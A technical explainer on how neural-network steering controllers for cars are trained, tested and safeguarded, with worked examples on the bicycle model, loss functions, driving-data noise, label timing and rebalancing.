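# Safety of learned steering controllers in autonomous driving

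## How a learned steering controller turns sensor readings into a steering angle

A learned steering controller is a neural network that takes a car's recent sensor readings and computes how far to turn the front wheels. The readings may include camera images, distances from a laser scanner (lidar), the car's speed and its position in the lane. In the simplest design, the network outputs a single number, the steering angle, and recomputes it many times a second.

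To train such a network by imitation learning, engineers record people driving and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output for each recorded situation is close to the driver's steering. In the main alternative, reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the weights are adjusted using a score for the resulting drive. With either method, nobody writes rules about what a lane marking looks like or how to take a bend. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that reinforcement learning is less dominant than imitation learning and see its best use as a supplement to it.

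Training fits the network's weights to recorded driving, so it constrains the output only in situations close to the recorded ones. An unusual image can therefore produce a steering angle that takes the car out of its lane or leaves the driver too little time to react. Testing against recordings can also make a controller look better than it is. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the controller recorded images and compare its output with the driver's steering. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the controller outputs. On the road, the controller runs in closed loop, where its commands move the car and so determine the next image. A steady error of a fraction of a degree barely affects an open-loop score, but in closed loop it can carry the car across the lane marking in under two seconds.

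### Steering angle, curvature and the bicycle model

The steering angle is the angle between the front road wheels and the car's long axis. The steering-wheel angle, which is how far the driver turns the steering wheel, is larger by a factor called the steering ratio. The curvature of a path is one divided by its turning radius, so a bend with a radius of 600 m has a curvature of 1/600 per metre and a straight road has a curvature of zero.

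The example car used here has a wheelbase (the distance between the axles) of 2.7 m, a steering ratio of 15, and a motorway speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h).

*Kinematic Bicycle Model*, an online tutorial, derives the link between angle and path from plain geometry. Merge the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, so that the car becomes a bicycle with wheelbase L. Assume that neither wheel slips sideways, which means that each moves exactly where it points. Now draw a line from each wheel at right angles to it. The two lines meet at the point around which the whole car is turning at that instant. The rear wheel, the front wheel and this point form a right-angled triangle whose legs are L and the turning radius R. The triangle's angle at the turning point equals the steering angle δ, because turning the front wheel by δ also turns its perpendicular by δ. Hence

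tan(δ) = L / R

The rear wheel covers v metres per second along a circle of radius R, so the car's heading changes by v/R radians per second. *bicycle kinematic model*, a set of engineering notes, writes the result as

turn rate = v · tan(δ) / L

A simulator applies this formula in short steps, each 0.02 seconds long in the software that the notes describe, and updates the vehicle's position and heading at each step. The formula also gives the curvature of the path, tan(δ)/L, and the lateral acceleration, v² · tan(δ)/L, which passengers feel as a sideways push.

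For the example car in the 600 m bend, tan(δ) is 2.7/600, which gives a steering angle of 0.258° at the road wheels and 3.9° at the steering wheel. Road-wheel angles in motorway driving are fractions of a degree. At 30 m/s, the car's lateral acceleration in this bend is 1.5 m/s².

The no-slip assumption becomes less accurate as speed and curvature rise, because the tyres deform and slide more. *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes how a car can then cross a lane boundary even though the plan, computed with the simple model, stayed inside it. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, trust the model only when the lateral acceleration stays below half of what the road's friction allows. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of about 1, this threshold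 is 4.9 m/s², which the example car reaches at a steering angle of 0.84° at 30 m/s, or 7.5° at 10 m/s.

Production software accounts for slip at speed, which the simple formula ignores. In openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the module in *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* converts a desired curvature into a steering-wheel angle using the wheelbase, the steering ratio, the sideways tilt of the road and a slip factor whose effect grows with the square of the speed. When it solves for the car's steady motion, it uses the no-slip model only below 0.1 m/s. With an illustrative slip factor of −0.001 s²/m² (negative is the usual sign), the example car at 30 m/s needs 1.9 times the angle in the same bend, 0.49° instead of 0.258°. The sideways acceleration in that bend, 1.5 m/s², is still far inside the range that Polack and colleagues consider safe for the simple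 model. They tested their rule on one simulated vehicle, so it is only a guide for other cars. The no-slip formula remains the common yardstick, and the figures below use it, but it overstates how sharply a given angle turns a car of this kind.

### Fitting the network to a driver

Each training example pairs a short history of sensor readings, for example the last two seconds, with how the driver steered. The network receives these readings together.

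A single image shows where the lane lies but not how fast the car is moving across it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) gives this as the reason its open driving model takes the current front-camera frame and the frame from one second earlier, stacked into one image, plus the car's speed. Stacking is the simplest way to give a network a history of frames. A recurrent network instead takes the frames one after another and feeds part of its own computation back in at each step, so that a trace of the earlier frames stays available. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists a recurrent design for steering, the C-LSTM, which puts a memory stage after the image-processing layers. Speed and lane position are single numbers, so engineers can append them directly to the features that the image layers have computed.

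A network can be trained to output the steering-wheel angle, which is easy to record because the car's internal data bus already carries it, but the angle needed for a given bend depends on the car. In the 600 m bend, a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 m needs a steering angle of 0.277°, while the example car needs 0.258°, and a different steering ratio widens the gap at the steering wheel. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chipmaker NVIDIA therefore trained their network to output curvature, 1/r, where r is the turning radius, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They avoided r itself because it becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns.

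Training then needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For n pairs, with hᵢ the sensor history, yᵢ the driver's steering and f the network, the usual choice is the mean squared error:

loss = (1/n) · Σ (f(hᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Suppose that in one training step the example car is in the 600 m bend and the driver's steering angle is 0.258°. The early layers have reduced the sensor history to two features with the values 0.5 and 1.0 (a real network has many more). The last layer multiplies them by the weights 0.20 and 0.30 and adds an offset, currently zero, so the output is 0.40°. This is 0.142° too high, and the squared error is 0.0202. The slope of the squared error with respect to each weight is twice the difference of 0.142 times the feature, which gives 0.142 and 0.284. For the offset, the slope is 0.284. Subtracting a tenth of each slope changes the weights to 0.186 and 0.272 and the offset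 to −0.028. With the same input, the network now outputs 0.336°, which reduces the squared error to 0.006. Backpropagation extends the calculation to the earlier layers, and training repeats the process many times over the whole set of recordings.

This loss does not include speed, so the surplus 0.142° gives a squared error of 0.0202 however fast the car is moving. If the controller holds that error for two seconds at 30 m/s, the car ends up 1.65 m to the side of where it should be, enough to put part of an initially centred car over the lane marking. At 10 m/s, the same error shifts the car by 0.18 m.

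Squaring the error also pulls the network towards the average where several steering angles are right. Suppose that at a fork, half of the recorded drivers steered 2° left and half steered 2° right. An output of 2° left has a mean squared error of 8, but an output of zero, which matches none of the drivers, has a mean squared error of 4, so training pulls the network towards driving straight at the divider. KE:SAI reports a similar effect in a network that outputs a path, where training with a regression loss produces an averaged path that runs between the lanes. It instead uses a planner that learns to turn random noise into one plausible path, which can in principle represent both branches and commit to one of them.

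### From ALVINN to the Udacity challenge

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, January 1989) describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its input was a 30 by 32 grid of camera pixels, an 8 by 32 grid of laser distances, and one number indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 values fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one curvature between sharp left and sharp right. One more output unit indicated the road's brightness. In training, the target activation was highest at the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 m ahead, and fell off across the neighboring units.

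Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images. On new artificial images it came within two units of the correct curvature about 90 percent of the time, and on the real van it followed a 400 m path through woodland at 0.5 m/s. A conventional vision system at the same university reached 1 m/s on that course with a faster computer, so the network was no better at driving. It was quicker to develop, however, taking half an hour to train, while the conventional system took many months to tune by hand. The laser contributed little, as Pomerleau saw no noticeable loss in performance when he replaced its readings with a constant, obstacle-free image.

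The 45 outputs avoided the averaging problem because they could represent two separate peaks of activation at once, and the van followed the highest. At a fork, however, the highest peak could be on the left branch in one image and the right branch in the next, which made the steering swing between them. Pomerleau also noted that a network needs examples of returning to the middle of the road as well as examples of accurate driving, a requirement that later imitation systems share. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a network that learned from a person's driving in under five minutes and reached speeds of up to 20 miles per hour, about 9 m/s.

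NVIDIA's DAVE-2, the system of Bojarski and colleagues, applied the same idea with a quarter of a century of additional computing power. On the road it used only one front camera. The network has nine layers, including a fixed one that normalises the pixel values. Five convolutional layers slide small filters across the image to extract features such as the edge of the road, and three fully connected layers combine these into a single number, 1/r. The network has about 250,000 weights and ran at 30 frames per second, so the example car on the motorway would travel one metre between outputs. Bojarski and colleagues designed the last three layers to act as the steering controller, but they admit that nobody can say where feature extraction stops and control begins in a network trained as a whole. This is awkward for safety work because there is no internal "lane position" to check.

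The team had about 72 hours of driving. For lane following, they kept only stretches where the driver stayed in lane and took ten frames from each second of video. They also increased the proportion of bends, because a network trained mostly on straight roads becomes biased towards driving straight. Finally, they added shifted and rotated views with corrected steering, so that the network would learn to steer back after an error.

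They evaluated the network in a closed-loop simulator, which shifted each frame of recorded video to match where the network's commands would have put the car. The simulator counted a human intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre. Each intervention counted as six seconds without autonomy, so ten in 600 seconds gave a score of 90 percent. On a typical real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also covered 10 miles of a divided highway without any intervention. If each takeover lasted the six seconds that the simulator assumes, 98 percent autonomy would mean twelve takeovers an hour.

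In 2016 Udacity, an online school, ran a public contest on this task. Entrants received images from a car driven by a person and had to predict the driver's steering angle with the smallest root mean square error, an open-loop measure. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) later searched three of the leading entries for faults and described how each used past images. Rambo, in second place, took the differences between three consecutive images. Chauffeur, in third, extracted features from each image and passed the features from the last 100 images to a recurrent network. Epoch, in sixth, used only one image.

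An error figure is hard to interpret without its unit and the car's speed. Tian and colleagues list a mean squared error of 0.06 for both Rambo and Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for 25° at the road wheels. Taken literally, that is a typical error of 6°, too large for any car to stay on a fast road. If 0.06 is really the root mean square error, the contest's own measure, the typical error is 1.5°, still several times the steering angle the 600 m bend requires. Much of the driving was presumably slow, with large angles. The score alone is not enough to determine whether these networks could hold a lane. *Development of an Autonomous Vehicle Control Strategy Using a Single Camera* (2018) describes how a team of Udacity students put a camera-to-steering network on a real car for a track event in 2017, with two days between the delivery of the car and the start of the event.

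### Networks that output a path

Most current research models now output a path instead of a steering angle. The path is usually a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times, and a separate controller works out the steering from them. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026) observe in *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* that several recent benchmarks accept only waypoints, so a network that outputs steering cannot take part unless its output is converted.

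The baseline in *PlanT 2.0* (2025) predicts eight waypoints covering two seconds of driving and uses them for both steering and speed. A variant uses 20 points along the route for steering and keeps the timed waypoints for speed. *AlignDrive* (2026) also separates the two tasks and gives each its own PID controller, which adds up multiples of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *SToRM* (2026) has a large language model at its core, but its final stage is still a pair of PID controllers, one for steering and one for throttle and brake.

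Pure pursuit is a common method for converting a path into a steering angle. It selects a point on the path ahead and finds the circular arc from the rear axle to that point. If the point is x metres ahead and y metres to the side, the arc's curvature is 2y/(x² + y²). A point 30 m ahead and 0.75 m to the left gives a curvature of about 1/600 per metre, which the bicycle model converts to a steering angle of 0.258°.

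By the same formula, a small error in the path can cause a large steering error if the controller steers toward a point too close to the car. If the network misplaces a point 30 m ahead by 10 cm, the error adds 0.03° to the steering angle and 0.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration at a motorway speed of 30 m/s. If the network predicts four waypoints per second, the first is only 7.5 m ahead at that speed, and the same 10 cm error adds 0.55° and 3.2 m/s², which is a sharp swerve. Designers therefore vary the lookahead distance with the situation, as in the steering controller of *PlanT 2.0*.

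Path networks keep much of the older technique. The input is still a sensor history, and training is still mostly imitation, with a loss that measures distance from recorded human driving. In closed loop, the networks still drive into situations that are missing from their recordings. Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop distance to the recorded path gives only limited evidence of safe driving, an objection that also applied to the Udacity scores.

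If the network outputs a path instead of a steering angle, software can compare the path with lane edges and other vehicles before the car moves. An angle would first have to be run through a model of the car. The training loss is measured in metres, and a metre at the lane edge means the same at every speed. A separate controller converts the path into a steering angle, accounting for the wheelbase and steering ratio. However, a badly tuned controller can turn a faultless path into a dangerous command, and limiting the network's output no longer limits the angle.

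Steering outputs remain viable. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues keep a network that outputs throttle, brake and steering, and attach the bicycle model to it during training. The model has a wheelbase of 2.9 m and a maximum steering angle of 0.6 radians (34°), and it converts the commands into waypoints in half-second steps. The loss compares these waypoints with the recorded positions. Every step of the model is differentiable, so the loss can be backpropagated through it to update the network's weights. The same angle error adds more to the loss at high speed than at low speed, because it displaces the car further. On four benchmarks the resulting networks matched or beat comparable waypoint models, and Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues report that the waypoint loss predicts driving results better than a loss on the commands. They argue that steering outputs also reduce the need for high-precision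 satellite positioning, which is a practical advantage in rural areas. The benchmarks do not establish how well the method steers on motorways, where the bicycle model's no-slip assumption is weakest.

### From the network to the front wheels

Several computations run at different rates between the network's output and the car's motion. In the outer loop described in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the network predicts waypoints, a controller derives a sequence of commands from them, the car carries out only the first command, and the network runs again on new images. The paper adds a step that refines the waypoints before the controller receives them. A faster inner loop corrects the car's motion. In the architecture of Polack and colleagues, which uses a conventional planner in place of the network, the plan updates ten times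 a second, and the steering controller compares the car's actual heading with the planned one a hundred times a second. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m between plan updates and 0.3 m between steering corrections.

The result is a steering command that specifies an angle, a curvature or a torque. An electric motor in the power steering carries out this command within its limits on force and speed, and the wheels follow after a short delay. Intervention is possible at each stage of this process.

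| Stage | What passes through | What can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Sensor readings and the driver's steering | Correction or removal of faulty records |
| Training | The loss | A soft constraint: a penalty for breaking a limit, which stays possible |
| Input on the road | The sensor history | A monitor: it raises an alarm but does not compute the steering |
| Network output | An angle, a curvature or a path | A hard constraint: a final layer whose arithmetic cannot produce a value beyond the limit |
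| Path | Waypoints | A check against lane edges and obstacles, or a choice between rival paths |
| Steering command | An angle, a curvature or a torque | A guard: a separate component that changes or blocks the command |
| Power steering | Motor torque | Limits in the steering unit, and the driver's hands |

A safety filter is a guard that replaces a command with the nearest one that a model of the car predicts to be safe. If a guard blocks a command instead, the car still has to steer, so the chain also needs a fallback, which can be the driver, a simpler controller or a controlled stop. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in Japan, NVIDIA's commercial design runs a conventional driving system beside its learned model Alpamayo, and an arbitration layer evaluates the paths from both in real time and picks one. The report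 gives no figures on how well the layer chooses.

All of these devices need a definition of danger. A steering command is dangerous if it breaks a stated safety limit in the car's current state, so the size of the angle alone doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. The table follows the example car as it leaves a straight line with a steering angle of 1°, which is 15° at the steering wheel.

| Speed | Turn rate | Lateral acceleration | Sideways shift after 1 s |
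|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.9° per second | 0.16 m/s² | 0.08 m |
| 15 m/s | 5.6° per second | 1.5 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 11.1° per second | 5.8 m/s² | 2.9 m |

That angle is a gentle correction in a car park, but on the motorway it takes the car out of its lane in about half a second. The lateral acceleration on the motorway is also beyond the range in which Polack and colleagues trust the simple model, so the 2.9 m is an approximation.

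The car's position in the lane matters as much. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.6 m lane, has 0.9 m on each side. At 30 m/s, the surplus 0.142° from the training example brings its wheels to the marking in 1.5 seconds, or in 0.85 seconds if the car is already 0.6 m off centre on that side. In the 600 m bend, a steering angle of zero, the smallest possible command, takes a centred car over the outer marking in 1.1 seconds. A check on the command therefore needs the speed, the distance to the lane edge, the car's heading and the curvature of the road ahead to tell a harmless angle from a dangerous one.

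## Finding and correcting noise in the driving data

A network can fit its recordings almost perfectly and still output dangerous steering angles, because the recordings contain errors. Clocks fall out of sync, sensors drift, and drivers react late, cut corners and differ from one another. These errors are noise, meaning gaps between the recorded steering and what a careful driver would have done, or between the recorded sensor readings and the real scene. Some noise cancels out in training if there is enough data. The rest shifts the output in a consistent direction, and more recordings of the same kind do not remove it.

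### Averages and probabilities

Suppose a parked trailer blocks the middle of a wide street and the example car approaches it at 10 m/s. Half of the recorded drivers passed it with a steering angle of +4° (left) and half with −4°. As at a fork in the road, the network minimizes its squared error by predicting the mean of the steering angles recorded with the same view. That mean is 0° here, so the network learns to drive into the trailer, and recording ten times as many drivers would not change that. If 60 percent of the drivers pass on the left, the mean is still only 0.8°, which moves the car 1.0 m sideways over the next 20 m. That is not enough, because a car 1.8 m wide has to move 1.9 m to clear a trailer 2 m wide.

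In *ODE Policy* (2026), a robot policy fitted to demonstrations that pass an obstacle on both sides hits the obstacle in this way. According to the same paper, however, such clear splits occur in only a small part of robot tasks, and on one common benchmark the actions recorded for the same observation differ only slightly. Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC* that a real network may also settle on one of the two sides instead of the mean.

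Drivers can also appear to disagree because the network's input lacks something they knew. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, steered one-tenth-scale cars around a 17 m track with networks that took single images as input. A network trained on fast laps hit the walls twice in ten laps at its training speed and 16 times when the car drove more slowly, because it turned too early and too sharply. Single images look almost the same at both speeds, so Tampuu and colleagues reason that a network trained on both fast and slow laps would have to output the average. Their data partly contradicts this, since a single-image network trained at various speeds drove well enough for them to record their fast and slow laps with it. Where the missing information is a number such as speed or a command such as "turn left", adding it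 to the input is the easiest way to prevent averaging.

A classifier avoids predicting the mean by dividing the steering range into intervals and outputting a probability for each. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is smallest when each probability equals the share of labels in that interval, so if 2 percent of the frames from a straight road are wrongly labeled "hard left", the network learns a 2 percent probability of hard left. This is harmless if the software always picks the most probable interval, but if it draws an interval at random from these probabilities ten times a second, the car receives a hard-left command every five seconds on average.

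### Biased labels, noisy inputs and late labels

Errors in the same direction shift the mean even when they are rare. Suppose 5 percent of the frames have a steering-wheel angle label 10° too far to the left and the other labels are correct. The mean moves by 0.05 × 10° = 0.5° at the steering wheel, which is 0.033° at the road wheels of the example car. At 30 m/s, this shift adds 0.19 m/s² of lateral acceleration and, if nothing corrects it, moves the car 1 m to the left in 3.2 seconds.

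In closed loop, the network normally steers back when the car drifts, so the bias causes a steady offset. If the network steers back by 0.1° for each metre off centre, this correction cancels the bias when the car is 0.33 m to the left of the lane centre. The car then stays at that offset, which takes up more than a third of its 0.9 m margin on that side.

Noise in the inputs acts differently, because it flattens the network's response. Let x be the true curvature of the road, with a mean of zero over the recordings, and let k·x be the correct steering angle. Blur, glare and worn markings mean that the network effectively receives z = x + u, where u is noise with a mean of zero and no relation to x. The straight line through the origin that best predicts k·x from z has the slope

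b = Cov(z, k·x) / Var(z) = k · Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

The noise drops out of the numerator because it is unrelated to the curvature, but it stays in the denominator. The fraction after k is called the attenuation factor. If the noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance, the factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the network steers 80 percent of the required angle. In the 600 m bend, it outputs 0.206° instead of 0.258°. The car's lateral acceleration is then 0.3 m/s² too low, and the car reaches the outer lane marking after about 2.4 seconds unless something corrects it.

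The factor depends on the recordings as well as the camera. On a mostly straight motorway, Var(x) is small, so the same camera noise flattens the response more. A sensor history helps because averaging ten frames with independent noise divides Var(u) by ten and raises the factor from 0.8 to 0.98, but glare that lasts for all ten frames does not average out. All the networks that Tampuu and colleagues trained tended to steer too little, which fits this mechanism, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

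Noise that first appears on the road is a separate problem, since the training may have been sound. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a camera-based controller that stayed in its lane on two tracks until the noise level exceeded about 2 percent, then left the lane in the curves.

If the software pairs each image with the steering from 0.2 seconds earlier, the network learns to turn 0.2 seconds late, which is 4 m at 20 m/s and 6 m at 30 m/s. When the example car enters the 600 m bend at 30 m/s and travels those 6 m straight on, its heading is 0.57° off. Even with the right steering angle from then on, the car drifts outwards at 0.3 m/s and reaches the lane marking after three seconds.

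Tampuu and colleagues measured the effect by deliberately pairing images with steering from different moments. They trained a network on each version of the data, then increased the speed until the car crashed regularly. The fastest safe laps took 8.5 seconds with simultaneous steering, 9.3 with steering from 50 milliseconds before the image and 10.3 with steering from 100 milliseconds before. Steering from 50 milliseconds after the image cut the lap to 7.4 seconds, faster than a skilled driver's average of 8.3, because it made up for the 24 milliseconds of computing time and some of the car's lag. With steering from 100 milliseconds after the image, the car could not complete a clean lap at any speed. But when they slowed the computation to 99 milliseconds, steering from 150 milliseconds after the image gave laps of 8.1 seconds, compared with 11.5 for simultaneous steering. The right label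 is therefore the steering that will suit the road when the command takes effect. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because slower computation also meant fewer commands per second and a person judged the highest safe speed.

### Mostly straight roads

In the raw fleet recordings behind *HelloWorld* (2026), a system that generates driving video, 82.8 percent of the clips are tagged "straight road". About half the steering values in the data for *PLM-Net* (2024), a steering network designed to handle delays, are close to zero. This imbalance does no harm when the network can tell a bend from a straight, because it can then learn the mean steering value for each view. When it cannot, either early in training or because the images are poor, the squared error pulls its output towards the mean steering value across all the recordings, which is nearly zero.

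A network can have a low open-loop error even if it cannot steer through a bend. With nine straight frames for each frame from the 600 m bend, a network that always outputs a steering angle of zero has a root mean square error of only 0.08°, but on the road it would leave its lane in that bend.

Muratov, Mehar and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case in *Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning*. Their student team drove a small car along indoor corridors and recorded camera images together with the joystick's steering, on a scale from −1 to 1. After training with squared error, the network produced the same command for practically any image, nearly straight and slightly to the right, and the car drove in circles. The command leaned right because the car pulled to the left and its drivers had compensated during recording. A network that extracts nothing useful from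 the images would produce this same command, which is the mean of all the labels.

Muratov and colleagues then tried most of the standard remedies. A classifier also chose "straight". Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency produced varied commands until the network overfitted and went back to "straight". Leaving out some of the straight images made the commands varied but not accurate. Larger networks, including NVIDIA's design, did no better. The team blames the excess of straight driving and the many small corrective movements, which gave nearly identical images different labels. They also had little data because the university closed before they could record more. They did not test these causes separately.

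A simulation in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle* (Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot, 2021) suggests that straight roads alone do not cause a collapse. The training labels came from an optimising controller, so they contained no driver noise, and the network received the coming points of the path instead of images. After training on straight paths only, the network stayed within 4.6 cm of the controller's path on a race track. With the same number of samples from straights, waves and spirals, the maximum deviation was 0.39 cm. But the simulated cars started at random positions relative to the path, so even the straight-path data contained plenty of steering. The corridor recordings probably lacked clear, varied steering that the network could link to something in the image.

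### When noise averages out

Random trembling of the driver's hands averages out over many examples if its mean is zero in every situation and training uses the squared error. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so noise of 2° at the steering wheel leaves about 0.2° after 100 similar ones. But frames from one drive are rarely independent. At 30 frames per second, a driver who keeps too far left in the lane for ten seconds adds 300 frames with the same error, and together they help average out errors little more than a single frame would.

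The mean error also has to be zero in each situation, not just over the whole data set. If drivers cut left bends to the left and right bends to the right, their errors cancel overall, but the network learns to cut every bend. Random timing errors can also distort the steering even when their mean is zero. If the timing shift varies between −0.2 and +0.2 seconds, averaging many shifted copies of a sudden turn of the wheel gives a gradual one. At 30 m/s, this turn stretches over 12 m, so the car begins to turn too early and reaches the full angle too late. With too little data, a network can also memorise individual errors instead of averaging them out. Engineers limit this by stopping the training when the error on held-out recordings no longer falls.

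### Synchronising and calibrating the recordings

Cleaning starts with timing, because a timing error makes good steering look wrong. The steering sensor usually reports over the car's data bus about 100 times a second, out of step with the slower camera. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017) smooths this signal and then takes one value for each frame. The production software behind *Learning a Driving Simulator* (2016), from the company comma.ai, timestamps every measurement and interpolates between neighbouring values. Smoothing with an average over the last 0.2 seconds delays the signal by 0.1 seconds, or 3 m at motorway speed. Centring the average on the frame avoids this delay.

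Triggering each picture with an accurate electrical signal is better still. *End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners* (2018) acknowledges this, but aligned its cameras with satellite time in software and considered the remaining error tolerable. Faults can also arise during a recording, as in *Augmenting End-to-End Steering Angle Prediction with CAN Bus Data* (2023), where the bus data and the video fell out of sync and needed realignment.

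The bicycle model can check both timing and calibration. A gyroscope measures the car's turn rate ω, and the steering angle that would produce it is arctan(L·ω/v), where L is the wheelbase and v is the speed. The residual is the recorded steering angle minus this value. Plotting the residual against time, speed and steering angle separates several faults that look alike in the raw data.

| Pattern in the residual | Likely cause | Repair |
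|---|---|---|
| Constant, on straights too | The steering sensor's zero point is off | Subtract the constant |
| Proportional to the steering angle | Wrong steering ratio | Estimate the ratio again at low speed |
| Grows with speed in the same bend | Tyre slip, which the simple model ignores | Add a slip factor to the model |
| One sign on entering a bend, the opposite sign on leaving it | A time shift | Slide one signal until the residual is smallest |
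| Single spikes | Lost or corrupted messages | Delete the frames |

Even a 1° error in the steering wheel's zero point affects every frame, and at 30 m/s it would carry the example car 1 m sideways in 2.3 seconds. Noise can also depend on the manoeuvre. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared its automatic labels for turn angles with a second estimate and found that the labels became less accurate in sharper turns, which a single average error for the whole data set would have hidden.

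These residuals compare one instrument with another, so they cannot reveal a driver's mistake. Engineers can look for such mistakes by comparing the driver's steering with the output of a network trained on other recordings. A large difference may equally mean a bad label or a rare situation that the network has not learned, and somebody has to watch the video to find out which.

### Removing, reweighting and correcting poor driving

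The simplest way to correct noisy data is to delete it. The open-source software that Tampuu and colleagues used lets the driver erase the last five seconds after a mistake, or mark bad stretches later. Deletion can also work on a large scale. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), removing the worst-ranked half of a mixed set of demonstrations led to better policies. But the tasks were robot manipulation, where hesitant demonstrations have little training value. *SynIL* (2026), also on imperfect demonstrations, lists smoothness among the available measures of quality. An emergency swerve on the road is not smooth, so a filter based on smoothness could delete the examples that matter most for safety.

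*SynIL* favours scoring each action and keeping all the samples. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do this without knowing which drivers are good. They treat each driver's data as a mixture of good and poor actions and train a classifier to guess which driver an action came from. Suppose drivers A and B supply equal amounts of data, and 80 percent of A's actions are good but only 20 percent of B's. A good action then has an 80 percent chance of having come from A and a poor one a 20 percent chance, so the classifier's estimate of that chance also serves as a quality score. The method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the drivers' skill. It needs drivers of differing skill and at least one expert judgement to identify which group of actions is good. Its second stage also requires practice in the environment, which for a car means a simulator.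 Pan and colleagues tested the method on standard control benchmarks.

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) compared human driving paths with large sets of alternatives and found an alternative with a higher quality score in 61.3 percent of scenes. Of the 45,413 human paths that scored below 95 out of 100, all but 160 lost weighted points only for slow progress, so filtering by this score would mostly remove cautious drivers.

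Engineers can repair a poor example's label instead of dropping the example. *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of openpilot, smooths the human driver's path over 10 m before using it as a target. This removes jitter but preserves the driver's position within the lane, so it doesn't correct misjudgements such as occasionally crossing a lane line.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on poor demonstrations in driving. The team collected 11,162 cases in which people took over from a learned driving system on production cars in three Chinese cities. Drivers often intervene too late or without need, so the team built alternative paths for the seconds before each takeover. They made some by shifting the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and others by varying the system's own plans. A second network, trained on expert driving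 and on the takeovers, scored the alternatives. An alternative replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher.

They tested the results in closed loop in 587 scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The deployed system succeeded in 70.9 percent of them. Imitating the takeovers directly raised this to 75.3 percent, and imitating the corrected paths raised it to 81.6 percent. Direct imitation lowered the success rate from 86.9 to 84.9 percent when another car cut in, and from 40.8 to 38.8 percent when the car had to pass an obstacle against oncoming traffic. These losses amount to about five scenes and one scene, respectively, while correction gained roughly 37 scenes over direct imitation. The selective rule replaced about a third of the paths before takeovers, and a looser rule that replaced more than three quarters did slightly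 worse. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test did not measure how other drivers would react to it.

### Rebalancing

The usual way to rebalance driving data is to sample rare situations more often. *FlowDrive* (2025), a path planner, weights each situation by about 1/f, where f is its share of the data. In its sample from the widely used nuPlan recordings, a million scenes include about 350,000 of a stationary car but only one of a lane change behind another vehicle. *HelloWorld* instead sets quotas, with 30 percent for straight driving and the rest divided among four classes of turn. This reduced 5.4 million candidate clips to 1.5 million. *PLM-Net* evens out the histogram of steering angles. It also mirrors images at random and reverses the sign of their steering angles, which removes any bias toward one side.

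Giving rare behaviours more weight in training should help. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) proves that weighting all samples equally makes a policy focus on the most frequent behaviour. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), inverse-frequency weights, which count rarer cases more, raised the share of correctly recognised lane changes by about 10 percentage points, from 63 percent for moves to the left and 80 percent for moves to the right.

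In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) advise against weighting by class frequency in complex data sets. Such weighting can give every frame of a long, steady bend a high weight, although most of the frames are redundant. They instead keep the frames in which the correct output changes from the frames before, which shrinks the data without losing information. Their system came first in one track of a 2024 simulator competition and second in the other.

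Rebalancing also amplifies the effect of label errors. If bends make up a tenth of the data, weighting by inverse frequency makes one wrong label in a bend count as much as nine on a straight. The automatic labels in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* were least accurate in sharp turns. The largest weights can therefore fall on the worst labels, so cleaning has to come before rebalancing.

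### Robust losses and outputs with several values

Some errors survive any cleaning, and a different loss can limit their influence. The mean absolute error is smallest at the median of the labels, not the mean. With 5 percent of the labels wrong by 10°, the median does not move. The Huber loss is a compromise that squares small errors and grows linearly beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 1° at the steering wheel, the same faulty labels shift the output by 0.053° instead of 0.5°, and the example car at 30 m/s takes almost 10 seconds instead of 3.2 to drift 1 m.

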